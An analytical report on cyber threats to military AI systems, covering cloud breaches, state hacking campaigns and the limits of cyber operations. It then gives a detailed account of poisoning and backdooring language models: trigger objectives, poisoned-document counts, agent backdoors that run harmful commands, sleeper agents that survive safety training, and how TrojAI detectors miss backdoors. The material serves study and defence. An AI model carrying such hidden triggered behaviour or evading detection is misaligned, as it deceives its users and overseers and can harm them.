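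Applications on Cloud One share much of their security. An application's owner could inherit 30 to 40 per cent of the required security package from the platform, and the Air Force hoped to raise that to 70 or 80 per cent. The contractor that developed the air-defence application connected it to Cloud One's systems for identity and access (SAIC's *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight*). With a shared login system, 150 teams do not each have to build their own, which would probably be worse in most cases. But an intruder in the shared layer may get past the protection of many applications at once.

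One of Reuters' sources said the hackers exploited a software vulnerability to reach a shared layer, the control plane, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory they could have checked which aircraft were fit to fly or tracked spare parts, but the source did not know whether they had. Reaching a control plane does not always give an intruder full rights over it, and no public account describes what rights these hackers had.

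People working on an upgrade discovered the intrusion in October or November. The Air Force then stopped moving back-office applications to Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator's rights. It also blocked updates to the applications already there, just as software makers were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws, which left known flaws unpatched for a time. All the disruption reported by The Straits Times followed from the discovery, rather than from anything the hackers reportedly did.

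A day later the Associated Press published a much calmer account, carried by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Its single anonymous source said that the hackers got in early in 2026, that the breach was "a minor nuisance" which touched no classified or mission-critical system, and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. Reuters had five sources, also anonymous. Both accounts can be true, since the hackers may have reached a powerful position and done little with it, or may have been confined to the unclassified part of the platform. Together the accounts imply that the intruders were inside for roughly seven to ten months before anyone noticed. That makes the AP source's reassurance harder to accept, because investigators can rule out only what they can check in their records from those months.

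The newest report, DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), appeared on December 4 and added little about the hackers. Nobody has publicly named a culprit, identified the vulnerability, or established how far the intruders got or whether they stole anything. There is no public report that they entered the air-defence application. A foreign state is an obvious suspect, though the published facts also fit a skilled criminal group. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, told DefenseScoop that the service had "no way to even track the incident properly". He resigned in 2021 and has since criticised the service's handling of Cloud One, so his remark is better evidence about the platform's design than about this breach.

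It isn't clear which contractor was running the platform when the hackers got in. Reuters reported that Leidos replaced SAIC in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company took over in May, apparently May 2026. If so, SAIC was still running the platform early that year.

*Cloud One*, a 2023 commentary in DefenseScoop by the platform's own team, reports a "100% success rate" against 10 million attempted break-ins a year. An Air Force engineer repeated the percentage to Parks. Ten million a year is about 19 a minute, so nearly all of these attempts must have been automated probes of the sort every large network receives. The rate also covers only the attempts that the team noticed, so it would still have been 100 per cent if an undetected intruder had been inside.

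### Access held for later

Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon's hackers do little except explore and collect new passwords. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war, because a water company holds too few secrets to justify five years of effort. Officials warned in a statement carried by TSA (2024), the US transport-security agency, that such attacks could also "impede military readiness". Troops and ammunition bound for the Pacific depend on civilian ports, railways and electricity.

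The agencies have good evidence that the hackers gained access but weaker evidence of why, which they infer from the choice of targets and from the hackers' silence. China denies responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the campaign at a closed meeting in Geneva, in remarks that the Americans present took as a warning about Taiwan.

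Intruders lose this kind of access over time. Suppose an owner has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a given foothold. After five years, about 30 per cent of such footholds would be left. An intruder who held three at the same target would have about a 65 per cent chance of still having at least one, assuming that finding one did not lead the owner to the others, though in practice it often would. A state that wants to be sure of cutting the power on a particular day therefore needs several ways in and has to keep renewing them. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Timothy Neslony (2026) draws on more than 20 years in American military hacking and describes footholds as fragile and often unusable by the time a commander asks for them.

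Salt Typhoon, the group behind the espionage in US telephone companies, got into a state's Army National Guard network between March and December 2024. The intrusion became public through a Department of Homeland Security memo, which Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025) summarises. The hackers took administrators' passwords, network diagrams, a map of locations across the state and personal details of service members. They also collected data traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. The memo describes an intrusion into only one state's network, which yielded information about the others, although the Daily Beast reported that the hackers had compromised the entire National Guard network.

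That information is useful for further break-ins. A configuration file, for example, shows how an owner has set up a router or firewall and which machines may connect through it. According to the memo's text in MeriTalk, Salt Typhoon had already used stolen configuration files to get into other networks. In 2023 and 2024 it took 1,462 such files from about 70 American organisations. The Guard was an attractive target because its units in about 14 states work with the centres that share threat intelligence with local government, and in at least one state a unit defends government networks itself.

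The National Guard Bureau told CSO Online that the attack had not kept the Guard from carrying out its missions. That may be true but not very reassuring, since the hackers copied material and no one has reported that they tried to disrupt anything. What they learned could help with espionage for years, or with sabotage if someone can turn it into an attack that works when it is needed.

### Why access does not easily become military effect

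Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argued in 2021 that an attacker wants three things from a cyber operation that get in each other's way:

- Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how severely the operation harms each target with how many targets it harms.
- Control is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the effects produced through it.

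The conflict arises because hackers must work through the enemy's machines. A hacking operation usually fails if the enemy discovers it in time to delete the malware or patch the flaw, whereas a bomb does its damage even if the enemy knows it is coming. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and get caught more often. Targeting more systems, or more sensitive ones, gives more people a chance to notice. Better control requires more study and testing, and often means leaving some targets alone. Maschmeyer therefore expects a gain in speed, intensity or control to reduce the other two, and a gain in two of them to cause a double loss in the third. An operation that maximises intensity and control might achieve a great deal, but it would take too long to be useful in an urgent crisis, and the enemy would probably find it first.

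Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, is a good example of this. Journalists who investigated it attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially confirmed it. The program changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings, and it is commonly estimated to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that it took five years to develop. Even so, its makers lost some control of it. Copies spread far beyond the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company found one in 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

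Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. The table gives his measurements for four of them.

| Target | Preparation | Result | Time to undo the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Hackers disrupted some computers but did not affect the election | 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout | 6 hours |
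| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout, but only part of the intended effect | 75 minutes |
| Ukrainian companies and others (NotPetya), 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed data in Ukraine and far beyond | Lasting damage |

The second attack on the grid took a year longer than the first and cut power for a much shorter time. It was also more ambitious, and the hackers achieved only part of what they attempted. NotPetya was quick and enormously destructive, but its makers could not confine it to Ukraine, and it hit Russian companies too. These results fit the trilemma. Maschmeyer also found no sign that hacking had helped Russia take Crimea or fight in the Donbas, and judged the strategic value of the first three operations negligible.

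Five operations are a small sample, though, and investigators attribute four of them to the same GRU unit. Preparation time may also include months when the hackers were just waiting for an order. And Maschmeyer measured strategic value mainly by whether an operation shifted the balance of power, meaning the two sides' material capabilities, which is a demanding test for a single operation. Healey (2022) objected that the verdict of "limited utility" left out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent, as they do in war.

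### Viasat, Kyiv and Caracas

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army. Viasat reported that the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device, moved to the part of the network from which staff managed the modems, and used legitimate management commands to overwrite data the modems needed to work. The intruders followed the usual steps and reached an administrative layer much like Cloud One's. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

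The attackers timed the attack very well but had less control over where it did damage. Modems failed across Europe, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The military effect is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said that the army had mainly used landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. The attack probably caused confusion in the hours when it was most useful to Russia, but it did not stop Ukraine from commanding its forces.

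Russian hackers needed months to prepare their most disruptive known attack since then. In December 2023 they wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said that the hackers had been in the network since at least May, and that the attack had not much affected the army's communications. In August 2023 the same service had reported stopping a quieter attempt by the GRU to get into Ukraine's battlefield information systems through tablets that Russian troops had captured. A spy in such a system could learn where units were without disrupting anything.

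The strongest recent evidence for hacking as a weapon comes from January 3, 2026, when US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had largely gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped open a path for the aircraft. US officials later told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and interfered with air-defence radar. The newspaper reported that power returned within minutes for most residents but took up to 36 hours in some districts near the base where Maduro was staying.

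These accounts come from the side that carried out the attack. US aircraft bombed targets around the city the same night, so outsiders can't tell how much the hacking contributed. But if the reports are accurate, the operation was well controlled, took effect at the right moment and helped a raid succeed, which is more than any of Maschmeyer's Ukrainian cases achieved.

The Caracas raid is consistent with the trilemma, because nobody has suggested that the hackers prepared their attack quickly. The United States planned the raid for months and chose the night, just as Russia chose the morning of its invasion. Slowness is a much smaller handicap for the side that starts the fighting, since it can wait until its hackers are ready. The side under attack would have to respond within hours, using whatever access it already had. By the same reasoning, Volt Typhoon's access would be most valuable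 in a war that China started at a time of its choosing, and would lose value as the war went on and the Americans found it.

Neslony argues that the trade-off reflects how Cyber Command built its force and is not "a law of physics". He says most of its operators can only use tools that others have written, while a few dozen experts can write or change them during an operation. After commanders saw hacking take months in the campaign against the Islamic State, they stopped asking for it in emergencies. He wants operations to deliver results within 30 minutes, with operators free to act within limits approved in advance and AI agents doing the slow preparatory work.

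Much of the delay he describes is organisational, and an army could reduce it. But several of his examples involve finding a hostage or supplying information to other agencies, which require little intensity in Maschmeyer's sense. He also accepts that attacks like Stuxnet take months or years. Better organisation would make every kind of operation faster, but an army would still have to choose between a hurried attack and a reliable one. Neslony's advice to combine hacking with other forces has better support. In Caracas, a few minutes of darkness were useful because helicopters were already on their way.

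### Which of these limits would protect an AI system

Maschmeyer's theory covers operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage something, but not spying, which includes stealing a model. The theft is complete once a copy of the weights has left the network, and nothing has to happen at a particular time. The trilemma therefore offers no protection against such theft, except that a large file is difficult to copy unnoticed.

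Frequent updates offer some protection against sudden sabotage. A hacker who wants a targeting system to fail on the first morning of a war must keep access until then and know which version is running. If the owner replaces the model or its software every few weeks, the hacker has to check each time that the attack still works, and each check risks detection. If the system failed, crews could also go back to older methods, provided they still had them. The US military has been replacing older systems with Maven, which makes going back harder.

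Quiet corruption, in which the system keeps working but gives slightly worse answers, avoids more of the limits. It has no deadline, so slow preparation hardly matters. Maschmeyer expects the risk of discovery to rise with the number of systems an intruder enters, but here the attacker can cause more harm without entering more systems, because an armed force itself copies one approved model to thousands of users and would distribute a corrupted one in the same way.

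Small errors are also hard to spot. Suppose a model normally misses 5 per cent of the vehicles in drone video, and an intruder raises this to 8 per cent. To detect the change with a standard statistical test (one with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change), the owner would need about 480 vehicles that somebody had identified independently. That is easy on a test range, but in a war analysts seldom learn what the model missed, and they might blame any increase in misses on the weather or better camouflage.

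Attackers still have limited control, because someone who corrupts a model cannot be sure which vehicles it will miss or whether the operators will rely on it that day. Stuxnet also worked by quiet corruption, including false readings, and its makers needed years of work and detailed knowledge of one plant to get a specific physical result. An attacker who wanted a model to overlook one particular convoy would face a similar task. Making the model somewhat less reliable in general would take much less precision. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. This should only slightly reassure the owner of a military AI system, because a gradual loss of accuracy is erosion. No state is publicly known to have corrupted another's military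 AI in this way, although a successful attempt would be hard to see from outside.

Finding the intruder may not end the harm either. Maschmeyer assumes that a victim who finds an intruder can remove the malware and recover. At Cloud One, the reported disruption began when the Air Force found the intrusion. With an AI system, the owner would also have to decide whether to trust the model again. The Air Force can reinstall a pay application from a clean copy, but an older copy of a model would not help if the intruders had tampered with the training data before that copy was trained.

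## Tampering with a model before it is used, and stealing it

An intruder who wants to corrupt a working military model must get into its owner's network. It may be easier to tamper with the model while its developers are building it, often in places that no armed force controls, such as public websites. The developers then carry the change into the military network themselves.

Some data poisoning only makes a model less accurate, which its developers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the attacker's chosen trigger appears.

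### What the attacker is trying to achieve

Suppose the developers have a clean dataset D, and training on it would give them a model f₀. An attacker slips in a small set of poisoned examples, P, so they actually train on D and P together and get a different model, f. The attacker has also picked a trigger t and an output y. The aim is then:

> Choose P, with |P| ≤ k, to maximise Pr[f(x + t) = y], subject to A(f) ≥ A(f₀) − ε.

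Here x is an ordinary input and x + t is the same input with the trigger added. The attacker can plant at most k examples, A is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and ε is a loss of accuracy too small to notice.

If f marks vehicles in drone video, t might be a pattern painted on a roof and y the label "civilian lorry". The developers test f on 10,000 images, and it is right 95 per cent of the time, as they expected. If none of those images contains the pattern, they cannot tell from the test how f responds to it.

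Ordinary training produces this behaviour because a rule that links t to y reduces the model's error on the poisoned examples. The rule barely increases the error on the clean data, where t hardly ever occurs.

Researchers at New York University demonstrated such a backdoor in 2017 with a model that read traffic signs correctly unless a stop sign had a small sticker on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) notes that these backdoors could survive when someone else retrained the model for a new task. It also describes poisoned images with correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

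### How many documents it takes

In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data matters much more than their share of it. Researchers used to measure poison by share, which made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who must supply 0.1 per cent of the data needs more text for a larger model.

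Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per weight. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

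The models learned from the poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. At the older benchmark of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model. A likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which makes up for the extra clean text.

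The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later, much smaller round of training that adapts a model to its job. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a harmless backdoor in models much smaller than the leading ones, which is a narrower result than many headlines suggested. The team also did not fine-tune those models into assistants. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

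In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack, a backdoor that made an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the first round of training, then gave the models a full course of later training on clean data. With 0.1 per cent of the first-round data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command for 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own computer would supply. It did so for 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests.

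In those percentages, a request counts as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The average success rate on a single attempt could therefore be as low as 8 per cent or as high as 93 per cent. Even 8 per cent is too high for an agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the command appeared for only 1.4 per cent of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. That was still ten times as many documents as in the earlier study, but the effect was much weaker once the behaviour was harmful and had to survive later training. They ran this test only once and only with the rare string, so the ordinary trigger might have worked better.

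It isn't clear whether the largest models are more or less vulnerable than smaller ones. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13 per cent in the smallest model to 93 per cent in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a milder kind of poison, which made models favour one company over its rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15 per cent. The results may differ because a bias towards a company persists differently from a fixed command. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading ones.

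### Getting poison into the data

Graf and colleagues also estimated the chance that text posted in a website's public comments would end up in training data. They ran the simulation on stored pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Comments survived conversion to plain text in 72 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent.

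To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. That would be tedious for an individual, but a state that already runs thousands of false accounts for propaganda has most of the equipment. It can also wait a year or two for developers to collect the text for a new model, which few criminals would do.

A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda may be a crude attempt at this. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year and that leading chatbots repeated its false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers later found that chatbots repeated them much less often, and mostly on obscure topics where they had few better sources. Chatbots also search the web as they answer, so neither result shows that the articles got into anyone's training data.

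### Hidden changes in ordinary programs

The US Air Force encountered the problem of hidden changes in the early 1970s, when it wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. It was considering an operating system called Multics, which had a good reputation for security. Two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tried to break into Multics and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They found exploitable flaws in the hardware, the software and the way people ran the system. They also warned that an enemy could plant a "trap door", now called a backdoor, while the manufacturer was writing or distributing the software.

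In a 1979 article, Schell described a test in which an Air Force team had planted a trap door in a manufacturer's master copy of an operating system. The trap door took up fewer than ten of about 100,000 instructions and opened only with a password. The manufacturer sent it out to customers with the rest of the system, and could not find it even knowing that it existed and how it worked.

Karger and Schell had also suggested hiding a trap door in a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer runs. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, developed the idea in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* and credited it to an Air Force report whose title he could not recall. The attack works in three steps.

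1. Thompson changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the login program's source code finds nothing, but the change is visible in the compiler's own source code.
2. He adds a second change, which takes effect when the compiler compiles a new version of itself. It inserts both changes into the new version.
3. He compiles the altered compiler once and then restores its original source code. All the source code is now clean, but every later compiler built with the altered one still contains both changes.

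Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would be even harder to find in microcode, the instructions built into the processor.

Software engineers can partly answer Thompson by compiling the same source code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. The owner of an AI model has no equally good check. The training data is the closest thing to source code, but nobody can read it all, and training the same model twice rarely gives identical weights. A second training run can also cost as much as the first.

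AI developers face a problem similar to the self-copying compiler, because they often train new models on text that older models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the preference, although they never mentioned owls. The effect appeared mostly when both models had started from the same base model, as successive versions of a military system often would.

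Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of trying inputs and checking outputs will find, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They also proved that examining the weights doesn't help for some simple kinds of model, but nobody has shown this for large language models.

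### Seven years of looking for backdoors

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in finished models. It chose finished models because government buyers often get a model from somebody else and never see the training data. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted detectors to identify the backdoored ones. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

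The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, to try to reconstruct the trigger. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful, especially on larger models.

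The programme scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector cannot separate the two groups, and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024).

In an April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0, but the test set had only 12 models. The testers had included a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they later tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. An attacker can accept a less reliable trigger if it will get many chances to work. In an earlier round, on smaller models that answered questions, using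 less reliable triggers typically lowered a detector's score by less than 0.05.

Detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts, which the TrojAI teams call natural trojans. A model whose training pictures showed cows only on grass may label any grassy picture a cow, and an enemy who discovers this can use it like a planted trigger.

When backdoors are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. In a batch of 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean models and, most likely, the one with the backdoor. The owner would then have to investigate about 51 models or discard them all.

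Removing a backdoor is no more certain than finding it. The TrojAI teams could weaken backdoors by retraining or pruning a model, which usually made it somewhat less accurate, but they could not guarantee that a backdoor was completely gone. Reese and colleagues also cite work on "sleeper agents", language models with deliberately planted backdoors. In that work, safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

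TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks in public collections of models, and the final report says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". That is somewhat reassuring about crude backdoors, but the detectors can miss backdoors in tests, so they could also have missed some in the public collections.

Researchers have since improved on some of these methods. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion weights each. The defender could examine the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Methods that search for a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor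 worked well.

That success is less impressive because the researchers had included the correct trigger among the candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. Defenders therefore need a way to narrow the search. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can help. On a public sleeper-agent model, it found phrases that resembled the trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor.

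In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined models' weights without running the models and correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew about the method could train a backdoor to evade it.

### The supply chain of a military model

An armed force that trains its own model still depends on many outsiders. Public data is the most exposed of its sources, but also where a state has the least advantage over other attackers. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that anyone could buy expired domains cheaply and change what later downloaders receive.

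Many developers skip the first round of training and start from open weights, a finished model that anyone can download. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. A matching fingerprint does not rule out tampering by the model's maker. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) describes planting triggers by changing a small number of weights after training, and points out that users often deploy a downloaded model without testing its behaviour.

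It can be hard to tell whether odd behaviour in such a model is deliberate. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious vulnerabilities about 19 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a planted backdoor, though the risk to users is much the same either way.

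Training and running a model also requires a lot of shared software. In March 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had done useful volunteer work on the tool for over two years before adding the backdoor. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, but such patience suggests a salaried team. Hosting services are another risk. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's AI service and in Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, that could have let one customer reach another's private models.

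Attackers can also tamper with a model through the people who work on it. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In 2019 The Intercept reported that low-paid online workers had labelled images for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, without knowing what the work was for. An intelligence service could place someone in such a workforce quite easily. Placing an engineer at a large AI company would be harder, but an engineer can do more damage. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging its model training by altering code.

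Chips are the hardest part to check. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed its own implants and sent the packages on. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world for decades. No comparable case involving AI chips has been made public, though a state that designs or makes them would have the opportunity to tamper with them.

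A state's access probably matters most near the end of this chain, in the fine-tuning data, the finished weights and the hardware. Anyone can post poisoned data on the web, but it then has to survive filtering and several rounds of clean training, and the attacker cannot know which armed force will use the model. Fine-tuning data for a military system is small and specific to the job, and little training comes after it. To reach it, an attacker has to hack a contractor, recruit an employee or tamper with a delivery, which are ordinary tasks for an intelligence service.

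### Stealing the weights

Theft is simpler than tampering because the thief doesn't have to predict how the model will behave. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and asked experts which kinds of attacker could use each one. It included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it or if experts judged it feasible.

The methods for stealing a model fall into nine groups. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen logins, breaking the system that checks logins, and going around that system, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy of the model. A fifth is specific to AI and includes model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers to many questions. The other four cover eavesdropping and entry to isolated networks, physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human spying. Physical access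 ranges from planting a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3, the level of large criminal groups and insiders, but feasible at OC4 or OC5, where RAND places leading state operations. This implies that criminals or insiders could manage most of the other 30. The scores are for a single attempt on an average technology company with basic security, so they overstate the danger to a well-guarded laboratory or a classified network, although a state can make many attempts. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but much less about spying and physical break-ins. They also agreed that nobody could be sure how feasible the AI-specific methods were.

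By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, neither of which took much skill. Meta had given Llama to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week somebody posted it online. The French company Mistral confirmed in 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

A leading model of 2 terabytes takes almost two days to copy out of a network at 100 megabits a second. A thief who slowed the transfer to 1 megabit a second to avoid notice would need about six months. But many military models are far smaller, because they have to run on a drone or a missile. A 100-megabyte model takes eight seconds to copy at the faster speed and about 13 minutes at the slower one. It would also fit on any memory card.

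### Stealing the know-how

A rival can also steal the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead of a rival's needs about one-eighth of the computing power to match the rival's performance.

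Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and employees' heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to learn them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying and exploiting lapses by staff as highly feasible even for amateurs.

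Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied material about the company's AI chips and data centres without hacking anything, according to US prosecutors. They said that, starting in 2022, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said that he was setting up an AI company in China at the same time, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was away. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

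A military example of an insight might be how a missile's software distinguishes a ship from a decoy. An enemy who learned this could build better missiles and better decoys. Stealing the weights may also reveal some of it, since an expert can work out part of a model's design from them.

### What a thief can do with a stolen model

The most obvious use of a stolen model is to run it, which spares the thief the cost of training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for the computing power that trained GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the safety rules and use the model without the developer watching. For a general language model, these advantages are large, at least until a better model is free to download.

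A copy of a targeting model may be less useful in this way. A model trained to find Chinese vehicles in American drone video is of limited help to China, which would rather find American vehicles. China would mainly use it to test its own camouflage in private. It could show the model pictures of its vehicles under different nets and paints and from different angles, then use whatever hides them. With the weights, it could also calculate which small changes to an image would alter the model's answer most, instead of guessing. An attacker without a copy can practise on a similar model, since inputs that fool one model often fool another, but the results are less reliable.

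Armed forces have long prized captured weapons for this reason. In July 1942 Americans found a nearly intact Japanese Zero fighter on an Alaskan island, repaired it and flew it. Test pilots learned that it rolled slowly at high speed and that its engine cut out in a sudden dive, and they told pilots in the Pacific how to escape it. Japan knew that it had lost an aircraft, but the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

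A stolen copy also helps an attacker tamper with the original. The attacker can plant a backdoor in the copy, run the acceptance tests the owner is likely to use, and adjust the backdoor until the model passes. The attacker then needs only one chance to replace the real file with the altered one, or to add examples that create the backdoor to the next round of training.

A stolen copy becomes less useful for testing attacks once the owner retrains the model, but it probably keeps some of its use. A new version trained on mostly the same data tends to share many of the old one's mistakes. Replacing the model is also slow if it runs on thousands of drones, and an owner who hasn't noticed the theft has no particular reason to hurry.

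## Deceiving AI in the field and the people who rely on it

A thief who copies a targeting model can use it to test camouflage in private. But an army can also deceive a model it has never obtained, by changing the scene, the radio signals or the text that reaches it. The model then works as designed but gives a wrong answer, which an officer may act on.

### Doctrine in Russia, China and the United States

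Russian military writers put hacking, jamming and propaganda under one heading, "information confrontation". According to CNA (2021), an American research organisation, it ranges from jamming battlefield radios to turning a population against its leaders through the mass media. CNA says Russia combined several of these methods in Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014. In 2018 Liam Collins, an American colonel who had worked with Ukraine's defence ministry, described one combination. Ukrainian soldiers would get texts telling them they were surrounded. Minutes later their families would get texts saying the soldiers were dead, and would phone the soldiers. Russian artillery would then fire at the place where many phones had become active.

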